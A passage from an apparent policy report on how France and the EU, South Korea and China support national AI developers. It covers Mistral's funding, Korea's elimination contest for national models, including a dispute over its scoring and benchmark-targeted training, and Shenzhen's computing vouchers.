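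State influence without investment gives a marginal developer no capital to stay in business, and it can force the developer to close. Anthropic withdrew its best models for part of June 2026 in response to a government order and still had record revenue in the following quarter. A smaller company with one important model and a few months of cash might not have survived the same order.

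## French and European support for Mistral

France is a shareholder in Mistral and one of its customers. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can run them on their own servers.

### Money, contracts and promotion

| Support | Public body | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, from 2023 onward | Bpifrance | Not disclosed for Mistral alone |
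| Shares, September 2026 | Scaleup Europe Fund (partly EU money) and Luxembourg | Not disclosed |
| Loan for a data center, March 2026 | Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, with five other banks | $830 million in total |
| Framework agreement, December 2025 | Armed forces ministry | Not disclosed |
| AI licenses and computing power, May 2026 | Caisse des Dépôts group | Price not disclosed; about 40,000 licenses at first |

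Bpifrance joined Mistral's first funding round, of about €100 million, and the €1.7 billion round that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led two years later, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). By the end of 2024, the bank had invested more than €1 billion directly in companies that build or use AI. That total includes investments in other French companies, including Poolside and H, and Bpifrance (2025) does not break it down by company. The bank's deputy chief executive testified that it put about €550 million into young technology companies of all kinds in 2025, according to a hearing transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026). Mistral's latest round was more than five times that amount.

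Mistral's $830 million loan, reported in European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*, pays for 13,800 Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Linklaters, a law firm that worked on the deal, names the seven lenders and calls the loan Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips. If Mistral doesn't repay, the lenders can claim the project's assets and income but little else.

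Public bodies also buy from Mistral. The French armed forces ministry awarded it a framework agreement on December 16, 2025, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders and guarantees little revenue by itself. In May 2026, the public financial group Caisse des Dépôts announced that it and its subsidiaries would jointly buy AI software and computing power from Mistral (Caisse des Dépôts, 2026). The purchase would start with nearly 40,000 licenses and could reach 100,000 users. The group's chief executive, Olivier Sichel, said that support for French technology companies had to come through orders, especially public ones.

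If each license cost €20 a month, 40,000 licenses would bring in €9.6 million a year, about 1 percent of the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue that Mistral expects to reach by the end of 2026. A million licenses would bring in €240 million, or 28 percent. A deployment of that size became plausible on June 16, 2026, when Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised a "sovereign" AI assistant for about a million state employees. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) names no supplier for it, and a government can build an assistant cheaply on open models instead of buying licenses.

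Lecornu announced €655 million of additional AI investment the same day. The money is meant for infrastructure, computing power, research and companies, and will be spread over the years to 2030, according to EFE's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026). The government did not announce a share for Mistral. The whole sum, about $760 million, would cover less than six days of OpenAI's expected 2026 spending on computing power. The money may also be slow to arrive, since Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly find it in the government's 2027 budget bill, presented on October 1.

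President Emmanuel Macron has publicly promoted Mistral. In February 2025 he urged television viewers to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. That June he appeared on stage with the chief executives of Mistral and Nvidia and called the companies' computing project "historic."

Help with land and power is harder to count as support for Mistral. In May 2025 Mistral said it would help create an AI campus near Paris with Nvidia, Bpifrance and MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that also backed Stargate. The campus company buys land, arranges permits and grid connections, and sells plots to data-center developers. MGX owns a majority of the company, and Bpifrance has a minority stake. Bpifrance's Thierry Sommelet testified that customers wanted three to four times the planned one gigawatt of capacity, and that most of this demand was American. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked how spending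 public money on Emirati- or American-owned data centers that serve American AI would make France more independent.

### The September 2026 round

Private investors have supplied most of Mistral's money. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Samsung, the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund led a €3 billion round. The round valued Mistral at around €21 billion, or one-fortieth of Anthropic's valuation. Mistral had previously raised $2.9 billion, according to figures from the data company Dealroom published by Dataconomy. It has now raised about $6.4 billion, less than 5 percent of what Anthropic had raised by October.

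The EU supports Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission promised €1 billion of the fund's €5 billion target, and investors such as the Danish state's export fund and the insurer Allianz provide the rest. ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund* noted that no French institution was among the founders. The fund completed its legal setup only in early August 2026, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises EQT in Its Role as Investment Manager* (2026), and was backing Mistral five weeks later.

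The Scaleup Europe Fund's first investment in a company is normally €30 million to €300 million, according to EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. If it put €300 million into Mistral and a fifth of that came from the Commission, the EU paid €60 million, or 2 percent of the round. EQT, the Swedish investment firm that manages the fund, makes every decision on commercial grounds, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, so the Commission didn't choose Mistral. But the Commission created the fund to keep promising companies in Europe, and Mistral was an obvious candidate.

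This round would probably have happened without public money, because Samsung and more than two dozen other backers took part. Bpifrance may have mattered more in the 2023 round, when Mistral was weeks old and a state endorsement could have reassured customers, although an American firm, Lightspeed, led that round.

### What is French about it

Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asks whether a company with American, Asian and Gulf investors still deserves to be called a French champion. The September investors don't control it. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) calculates that their new money bought less than 14.3 percent of the company in total. France can also block a takeover without owning shares. An investor from outside Europe needs the economy ministry's permission to acquire more than 25 percent of the votes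 in an unlisted French company that works on a critical technology such as AI.

Mistral's weaker point is hardware, because it trains on chips from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder. If the US government stopped chip exports, the chips already in France would keep working and customers would keep the models they had downloaded, but Mistral would struggle to train competitive successors. Mistral therefore protects European users much better against a sudden loss of access to AI than against falling behind over several years.

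Mistral's best-known new customer is also American. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity for its own cloud and AI services. The companies called the deal "multibillion-dollar," but Microsoft declined to give the exact amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal*). Microsoft already owned shares in Mistral but did not join the September round. The deal gives Mistral income to build data centers it could hardly afford otherwise, and some of the chips it installs in Europe will serve Microsoft's customers.

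### What EU law lets a state do

EU law requires public buyers to open contracts above a certain size to competition from companies in every member state, so a French ministry can't simply choose a French supplier. A World Trade Organization agreement also gives American companies access to many of these contracts. Governments have more freedom in defense, where a treaty exception lets them protect essential security interests.

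Buyers can get much of the same effect by requiring that a model run on their own servers or that foreign law can't reach their data. France's SecNumCloud label for secure cloud services limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent each and 39 percent together. Mistral's own data centers could fail to qualify if its non-European investors together hold more than 39 percent, although a customer could still run Mistral's models on another company's certified cloud. The label allows non-European technology. The French defense company Thales, for example, offers a cloud under the same rules that uses Google's software.

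Subsidies face tighter limits. The EU treaty prohibits state aid that favors particular companies and distorts trade between member states, unless an exemption applies.

| Route | Limit for one company | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| Small aid of any kind | €300,000 over three years | Not needed |
| Aid for developing a new product | €25 million per project | Not needed if the project meets set conditions |
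| Aid for industrial research | €35 million per project | Not needed if the project meets set conditions |
| Larger aid | Whatever the Commission accepts | Needed before payment |
| Investment on market terms | None | Not needed, because it isn't aid |

The research exemptions also limit the state's share of costs. For product development by a large company, the limit is 25 percent, or 40 percent if the company shares the results widely, for example as open-source software. On a €60 million project, France could pay up to €15 million, or €24 million if Mistral's open release qualified. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so grants of this size can't close the spending gap between the two companies.

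The last row explains why so much French support takes the form of shares and loans alongside private investors. If a private fund buys shares at the same time and on the same terms, the state can easily show that it acted like any other investor. But additionality is then low, because someone else was willing to pay the same price, so the rules steer the state toward the investments that least need its money. Money that the EU's own institutions manage mostly falls outside the state-aid rules, and groups of member states can seek approval for joint projects on easier terms.

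Two planned reforms would strengthen European preference. In April 2025 the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years and set common rules for how public bodies buy cloud services. The Commission has also promised to revise the procurement directives so that public buyers can favor European products in strategic sectors. Neither reform was in force in late 2026, and the European Parliament and member states usually take well over a year to negotiate such laws. The regulation behind the research exemptions was also due to expire at the end of 2026, and the Commission has been revising it.

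A European preference would help Mistral more than most companies because it has few European rivals of its size. How much it would help depends on the definition of "European." A rule based on where a company has its headquarters or keeps its data would suit Mistral, but a strict ownership test might exclude it. No developer could meet a rule that required European AI chips.

### A step behind the frontier

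In early 2026, Mistral Large 3 scored roughly half as many points as the best American models on an index that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compiles from several benchmarks. Mistral and its American competitors have both released newer models since then. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026) names Medium 3.5 as Mistral's flagship and reports that it beats models several times its size on popular coding benchmarks. That efficiency is impressive, but it matters little to customers who want the most capable model.

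The gap in computing power is wider. The new chips near Paris brought Mistral to 44 megawatts, about 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It aims to reach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, which would be a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 level. Mistral would not count as a frontier developer under any strict cutoff.

FW.MEDIA argues that Mistral has changed from a research laboratory into an infrastructure company, so it now also has to find land and electricity and replace its chips before they become obsolete. Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centers in France and elsewhere in Europe (Euronews, 2026), more than it raised in the whole September round. Selling computing power isn't necessarily a retreat, since other AI developers have also begun doing so as chips grow scarce. Mistral still plans to use its new money for frontier research. But customers who choose it for control over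 their data, or for chips located in Europe, will pay whether or not its next model catches up with competitors.

Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft that Europe needs its own supplier because politics can affect access to AI. This argument became much stronger in June 2026, when the US government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Adding a second American supplier gives little protection, since a future order could cover both companies. Such an order would not cover Mistral, though the US could still restrict its access to new chips.

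A weaker supplier can also hold down prices. Suppose a company values the best American model at 100 and Mistral's at 70, and Mistral charges 20. The company gains 50 by choosing Mistral, so the American developer can't charge it more than 50. Without Mistral, the developer could charge up to 100. Open Chinese models, which are often free, can also hold down prices, so the benefit from Mistral is largest for armies, banks and ministries that refuse to use Chinese models.

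### Aleph Alpha and other European developers

Germany's Aleph Alpha was once the other leading candidate for a European AI champion. In November 2023 it announced a funding package of more than $500 million, mostly from German companies such as Bosch and the retail group Schwarz. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company turned toward helping customers use AI, including models from other developers.

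French support for Mistral probably did not cause Aleph Alpha's change of strategy in September 2024, which came before Mistral's agreement with the armed forces, its deal with Caisse des Dépôts and its two largest funding rounds. Mistral had already raised over €1 billion, but much of it came from American funds that had shown little interest in Aleph Alpha. European money was also going to North American rivals. The German software company SAP invested in Aleph Alpha, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere on the same day in 2023. Mistral may have taken some customers and researchers from Aleph Alpha, but competition from much richer American developers is the more likely cause.

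There has been little sign since then that Mistral has used up the capital available to others. AMI Labs, also based in Paris, raised about $1 billion in 2026. Even a €300 million investment in Mistral would take only 6 percent of the Scaleup Europe Fund's target.

Public purchasing could harm smaller developers more than public investment has. Bpifrance's Sophie Rémont told the inquiry about three state-funded office software projects whose developers had to rethink their business plans because another part of the government was developing a competing product. A first public customer helps a start-up prove itself, and these companies could no longer count on one. If a million French civil servants use the same AI assistant, the next French developer could have the same problem.

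## South Korea's elimination contest for national AI models

France backed a company that private investors had already chosen. South Korea instead funded five rival teams and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. NASA used the same method to select its crew capsules.

### Five teams and a target of 95 percent

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the national AI foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt to particular tasks. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose five. Two of them, LG AI Research and the mobile operator SK Telecom, belong to large conglomerates. The others are Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's leading search engine; NC AI, a subsidiary of a game publisher; and Upstage, a start-up. The ministry rents chips for the teams, buys training data for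 them to share, and tests their models about every six months. It planned to pick two finalists by the end of 2026 and give each 1,000 chips throughout 2027.

The goal was a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The target rises whenever the leading models improve. For example, a Korean model that scores 57 on a test meets the target if the best model scores 60, but if the best model reaches 70 a year later, a score of 57 is only about 81 percent of the best.

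The public support is small by frontier standards. In the second half of 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from 768 in the first half. Ahn (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* that a ministry official put the rental cost at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months. A B200 is equivalent to roughly 2.3 H100s, so the state gives each team the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s. OpenAI had more than 700 times as many at the end of 2025.

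### The January cut and training from scratch

The contest's strictest rule barred teams from using published weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output. The ministry let teams borrow published designs, but they had to start from random weights, as training normally does, and do all the training themselves.

Around New Year 2026, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Upstage showed its training records to outside engineers, and the accuser apologized. Naver's model did use weights from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, in its vision encoder, the part that converts images into a form a language model can process. Naver acknowledged this and defended it as a sensible engineering choice.

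On January 15 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for breaking the independence rule, although its score would have kept it in the contest. It also eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score.

In the entry model, the rule raises the fixed cost *F* because it prohibits the cheapest way into the market. In return, Korean engineers learn to do the most difficult part of the work. That benefit is larger for a language model than for an encoder.

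The ministry had planned to drop only one team in January, but it eliminated two, Naver and NC AI. It then changed its rules and opened a fourth place to any company, including those two, which declined to apply. In February the place went to Motif Technologies, a small start-up that had failed to make the original five.

The choice of judges later became an issue in parliament. Five of the eight evaluators who chose the additional contestant had judged earlier rounds, and three of those five had taken part in the January elimination, according to Choi (2026), *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Using the same judges keeps standards consistent but also carries over any biases they have.

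### The August round

On August 18, 2026, the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. The ministry at first published only the averages and ranges of the scores, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*.

| Category | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
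|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis index, whose nine tests cover coding, scientific reasoning, office work and other skills. The other 15 came from a Korean government agency's test of Korean language and safety. Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the index. Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry called Motif 3 the best model from any country other than the United States and China.

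The ministry published more detailed scores on August 27, after Motif objected. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the totals, and *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (Kim, 2026) gives the user ratings. Subtracting the user ratings from the totals gives each team's combined score for benchmarks and expert reviews.

| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Benchmarks and experts (of 75) | Users (of 25) | Total |
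|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 51.5 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 51.8 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 51.7 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

On the first 75 points, Motif was second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG was last. The user ratings reversed this. Without them, the ministry would have eliminated LG, although Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, had told reporters that no single category was decisive.

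The users were 49 AI specialists, whose ratings counted for 15 points, and 185 members of the public, whose ratings counted for 10. Ryu also said the public's ratings did not change the outcome. If so, the specialists alone put LG more than 1.6 points ahead of Motif.

These users all knew which company had built each model. Nobody has measured how much that affected their ratings, but Motif finished only 3.2 points behind LG, so a modest preference for familiar names would have been enough to change the result.

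### How a 16-point lead became a 4-point lead

The ministry converted the Artificial Analysis index to its 25-point scale by dividing each score by four. Motif's score of 47.4 (Yoo, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'*) became 11.9 points, and LG's 31 became about 7.8. Motif's 16-point lead on the index therefore shrank to about 4 points in the contest.

The ministry could also have given the best team the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion. LG would then have received 31/47.4 × 25, or about 16.4 points, and Motif's lead would have been 8.6 points.

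| Team | Actual total | Total if the best index score earned 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| Upstage | 69.9 | 80.2 |
| Motif | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| LG AI Research | 69.0 | 77.6 |

The index would still have counted for 25 points, but LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. The ministry's method is defensible, because a team's points don't depend on who else enters. But a category's influence depends on how much the teams' scores differ as well as on its official weight. The index and the user ratings each counted for 25 points, but the user ratings had more influence because they were more spread out.

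### Motif's objection

Motif accepted the result but filed a formal objection nine days later. It asked the ministry to publish detailed scores and the reasoning behind the expert reviews, and to say whether users had known which company made each model. It also challenged the conversion formula. The company said it was not trying to overturn the decision or enter the third round (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

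The ministry replied that the project was meant to produce models that performed well and that people would use, so it had raised the weight of usability in the expert reviews from 10 to 15 points and given 25 points to users. The teams had agreed to these criteria, and the ministry had published them in advance.

That is a good answer to the complaint about weights, since Motif knew them when it competed, but it does not explain the expert scores. After the ministry released the numbers, Motif asked how the ministry had chosen the experts and what standards they used. Employees of rival companies told Jang and colleagues that Motif kept changing its complaint, and one argued that naming the experts would drive them away in a country with few qualified people. But another agreed that outsiders could not tell how the experts had arrived at their scores.

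The government agency that runs the contest dismissed Motif's objection on September 10. Its notice reportedly gave no specific reasons, and the ministry promised to explain the decision to the company separately (Kim, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각*).

### Doubts about the final round

On the day of Motif's objection, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a technology that changes every three to six months. In September, Korean media reported that the ministry might cancel the last round. Bae replied on Facebook that the round would go ahead.

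The ministry then changed the project's goal. Ryu said in October that the project would focus on models for particular industries, while a separate 4.7 trillion won program would aim to build frontier models. According to Nam (2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*), the two finalists will still get 1,000 chips each, but they can either join the frontier program or develop their models for industry. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the older project will keep a distinct purpose, because companies and public agencies would probably prefer a frontier model if Korea built one (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

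The three teams must deliver their models by the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to finish its evaluation in mid-February. In early November, the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names from users. Officials had earlier objected that users can often identify a model by asking it questions. Some teams replied that imperfect anonymity is better than none, and an industry source told Kim that the discussions were heading toward a blind test.

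### What a staged contest can reveal

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson gave the classic argument for running several projects at once. Early work is cheap compared with full development, and it shows which approaches are promising. A government can therefore save money by starting several projects and deciding later which to finish.

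Suppose each of five teams has a 30 percent chance of being able to build a first-rate model, and nobody can tell in advance which ones can. A trial costs 1 unit per team, and full development costs another 9 units.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one team at the start | 10 | 30 percent | 33 |
| Try all five, with a perfectly accurate trial | 12.5 | 83 percent | 15 |
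| Try all five, with a trial that reveals nothing | 14 | 30 percent | 47 |

In the second row, the state stops after the trial if no team passes, so it doesn't always pay for full development. With a less accurate trial, a state that always funds one winner pays 14, and the contest is worthwhile only if the winner's chance of success is above 42 percent.

Korea's evaluations do not look very accurate by this standard. LG had the best benchmark score in January, 33.6 out of 40, and the lowest score on the Artificial Analysis index in August, as Seo (2026) noted in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*. The two rounds used different tests, so the scores are not directly comparable. LG also said that it had more than tripled the size of its model and expected the benefits to come later, as Park (2026) reported in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출*. That could well be true, but a contest that eliminates a team every half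 year penalizes this kind of investment. LG was not eliminated, but a smaller company that made the same investment might have been.

The trial is also too small for choosing a frontier developer. It shows which team does best with about 1,000 government chips plus whatever it can add. Managing 100,000 chips involves different problems, such as keeping a training run going while hardware constantly fails.

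### Duplicated work and the number of finalists

Several teams competing for one prize repeat much of each other's work. In Gordon Tullock's model of contests, each team's chance of winning equals its share of all the teams' spending. If *n* identical teams compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With fewer teams, there is less duplication and each team puts in more effort. For a prize of 100, five teams spend 16 each and 80 in total, while two teams spend 25 each and 50 in total.

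Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee extended this reasoning in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), finding that two is the best number of contestants for a wide range of research contests. Korea's plan for two finalists fits this finding, but the theory assumes a sponsor who cares only about the best entry and the cost of getting it. A government that also wants a spare supplier or a variety of developers should keep more teams.

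Ending the contest would reduce duplication, but it would not by itself bring any Korean company to the frontier. If the ministry gave all the chips for the current round to one team, that team would have about 3,000 B200s, or 0.4 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Ryu reports that when the ministry asked the teams whether to keep dividing chips among competitors or pool its resources, they said that competing at the frontier would require pooling.

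### Training for the test

A team whose funding depends on a published test has good reason to train for that test. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, approached several of the Korean teams around July 2026 and offered to improve their benchmark results. It later described itself as Motif 3's "sole data partner" and advertised the model's scores. Seo (2026) found in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* that two of the benchmarks AfterQuery listed are among the nine in the current Artificial Analysis index.

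Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said the company bought the data to make its model better at acting as an agent, and that higher scores were a consequence. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorization or of overfitting, which means learning a test's particular questions instead of the skill behind them. But it sees only a model's answers, not the training data. A developer can also target a benchmark without any memorization, by training the model on the same kind of task. That might also make the model more useful, so cheating is hard to distinguish from good training here.

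The survivors want benchmarks to count for less in the final round, as Seo (2026) reported in *'벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*. All three scored well below Motif on the index, so they have an interest in this change. The change would also give more weight to the expert reviews, which are even harder for outsiders to check. Replacing the benchmark questions in every round and keeping the new ones secret until the teams submit their models would make targeted training harder without giving the judges more discretion.

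### The advantage of large firms

The ministry eliminated Naver, one of the best-known technology companies in the country, in the first cut. A government running such a contest has reasons to keep large companies in it, because they can add their own money to the state's, they already have customers, and eliminating them causes more controversy. The ministry offered Naver a way back, but the elimination makes it hard to argue that large firms were safe.

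The usability criteria gave established companies a less obvious advantage. The ministry praised SK Telecom's model for its large commercial deployments and Upstage, a start-up, for connecting its model to the internet portal Daum. A company with millions of existing customers can show this kind of use within six months, but a research start-up like Motif usually can't. Rewarding practical use is reasonable if the ministry wants models for industry, but it is a poor way to find the team most likely to build a much better model in three years.

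### Japan's repeated calls

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry supports AI developers without an elimination contest. Its Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) began in February 2024. The ministry pays for computing power for roughly six months, then invites new applications. It supported 10 projects in the first cycle, 20 in the second and 24 in the third, which started in summer 2025.

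Teams that finished a cycle and teams that the ministry rejected can both apply for the next one. Under these rules, Motif could have come back half a year later with a better case. A rejected Japanese applicant also avoids a nationally publicized defeat. Ryu acknowledged that the Korean contest had stigmatized the companies it eliminated. If investors and customers conclude that a start-up's technology is bad, the start-up can lose more than the chips are worth.

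GENIAC also has drawbacks. It spreads money over many fields, including robotics and drug discovery, instead of building toward one large training run. The ministry never has to identify the best developer, so it learns less about how the teams compare. GENIAC has helped Japanese companies train respectable models, some from scratch, but none near the frontier. By the end of 2025, the Japanese government was also planning to concentrate support, with about 1 trillion yen over five years for a joint effort involving SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks.

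### Whether Korea gained or lost developers

All six participants were training models before they joined the contest, and Naver and LG had each introduced a large language model in 2021. The contest probably changed what they trained. SK Telecom had built its most capable earlier model on Alibaba's Qwen, but for the contest it trained a 519-billion-weight model from scratch. LG went from a 32-billion-weight model in mid-2025 to a 236-billion-weight one by the end of the year. Both companies might have built larger models anyway, since developers elsewhere were doing so, but the contest's deadlines and its rule that models be trained from scratch put strong pressure on them to do so.

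The free computing power mattered most to the start-ups. Six months of it was worth about 40 billion won, or about 0.5 percent of what SK Telecom earns in that time, given its annual revenue of about 17 trillion won. For Upstage, it was worth almost two-thirds of the 62 billion won the company raised from investors in August 2025. If any developers needed this support to build their models, they were therefore Upstage and Motif, one of which is still receiving it.

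Companies that lose public support can keep operating. Naver already had its own data centers and a large business that uses its models. NC AI said it would concentrate on AI for particular industries, which makes it less of a general-purpose developer. Motif wanted the detailed results partly to guide its future models, so it evidently plans to continue. Ryu ruled out special help for the company but said it could apply to other government programs. Kakao and KT, which the ministry turned down in 2025, also train their own models. Both had already formed partnerships with American companies, Kakao with OpenAI and KT with Microsoft.

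The number of Korean frontier developers depends on the cutoff. The project originally aimed for models within 5 percent of the world's best. By that standard, Motif 3, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, would qualify only if no model scored above about 49. With a cutoff of 30 points, four developers in the August round qualified, and the ministry stopped supporting one of them. With a cutoff of 40, only Motif qualified.

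## Chinese state support across many developers

In China, the central government, provinces, cities and even city districts all support AI developers, each with its own money and conditions, whereas South Korea ran one national contest under one set of rules. *China’s Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls this "managed pluralism". China and the United States are the only countries with several developers so close to the frontier, so China is the obvious place to look for evidence that public support increases the number of competitive developers.

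### The "national team" and the firms that lead now

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to run national AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. The press called them the "national team." Members were supposed to share tools and data with smaller firms, so the designation did not give them a monopoly, but investors and local officials could see which companies Beijing favored.

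| Leading developer | Founded | On the 2017–2019 lists? | Main early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1999 | Yes | Its own profits |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | No | Private investors, later joined by state-owned ones |
| Moonshot | 2023 | No | Venture capital and Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No | The hedge fund High-Flyer |

Only Alibaba appears on both lists. The other four early members also train language models, but they have attracted much less attention abroad.

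This test is slightly unfair because the ministry was choosing firms for particular applications five years before ChatGPT, and it could not have picked two companies that did not exist until 2023. But not knowing which technologies and firms will emerge is also the main problem with choosing champions early. If Beijing had reserved its support for the 15 companies, it would have excluded three of the four developers in the table. Some of the 15 later backed the newcomers. Alibaba bought roughly a third of Moonshot in 2024, and Tencent and JD.com reportedly invested in DeepSeek in 2026.

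### Public money in private funds

Much of the state's money reaches companies through investment funds. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, cites figures from the data company Zerone on commitments to China's private-equity market across all industries. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of these commitments in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, as Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth retreated. The money passes through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds, so a start-up can receive public money without pitching to an official.

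The central government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) AI fund in January 2025. A month later, Shenzhen announced a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics (Xinhua, *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund*, 2025). Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, set a target of more than 100 billion yuan for AI funds in a draft plan (Hangzhou government, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025 年版）*, 2025). These figures are fundraising targets, and model developers compete for the money with companies that make robots, chips and applications.

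In March 2025, state-owned investors from three cities put money into Zhipu, a developer based in Beijing. Investors from Hangzhou put in more than 1 billion yuan, those from Zhuhai 500 million and those from Chengdu 300 million. Together, the investments equaled about 60 percent of Zhipu's 2024 loss of nearly 3 billion yuan.

### A computing voucher in Shenzhen

Computing vouchers are smaller and much less selective. Shenzhen, where Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters, set aside up to 500 million yuan ($68.6 million) a year for two years to support model development and training, as Shenzhen Daily reported in *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau sets out the voucher rules for developers in *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) and for the companies that rent out the chips in *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南*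 (2026).

Suppose a two-year-old start-up wants to rent 4 million yuan of computing power.

1. It signs a contract with a provider on the city's approved list. It must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year, and the contract can cover training and the test runs that check its results.
2. It applies online, within a window that ran from October 10 to November 10 in 2025. It submits the contract, audited accounts, tax records and proof that the project's leader and two main members work full-time in Shenzhen.
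3. The bureau checks the application, publishes its proposed list for objections and decides within 60 working days. The start-up gets a voucher for up to 2 million yuan.
4. The start-up trains its model. It pays the provider 2 million yuan in cash and covers the rest with the voucher.
5. The provider claims the other 2 million from the city, with invoices, bank records and evidence of what the training produced. It waits up to another 60 working days for a decision.

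The provider therefore covers the city's share until the work is finished. It also can't have any ownership ties to the start-up, which makes sham contracts harder to arrange.

The city's voucher covers up to half of the bill, or 60 percent for companies less than a year old, with a cap of 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) per applicant each year. The cap makes the voucher worth little to a large developer.

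| Yearly computing bill | Largest voucher | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million yuan | 2 million yuan | 50 percent |
| 20 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 50 percent |
| 200 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 5 percent |
| 2 billion yuan | 10 million yuan | 0.5 percent |

In the entry model, halving every firm's fixed cost raised the number of firms from four to six. Shenzhen's vouchers halve costs only for developers with computing bills of up to 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million. OpenAI spent well over a thousand times as much on research computing in 2024. The vouchers also exclude the cost of answering customers' queries, so they don't help anyone undercut a rival's prices. They can help small developers enter the market but can't create a frontier developer. Shenzhen couldn't create one by concentrating the money either, because its whole yearly budget for models is 1.4 percent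 of what OpenAI spent.

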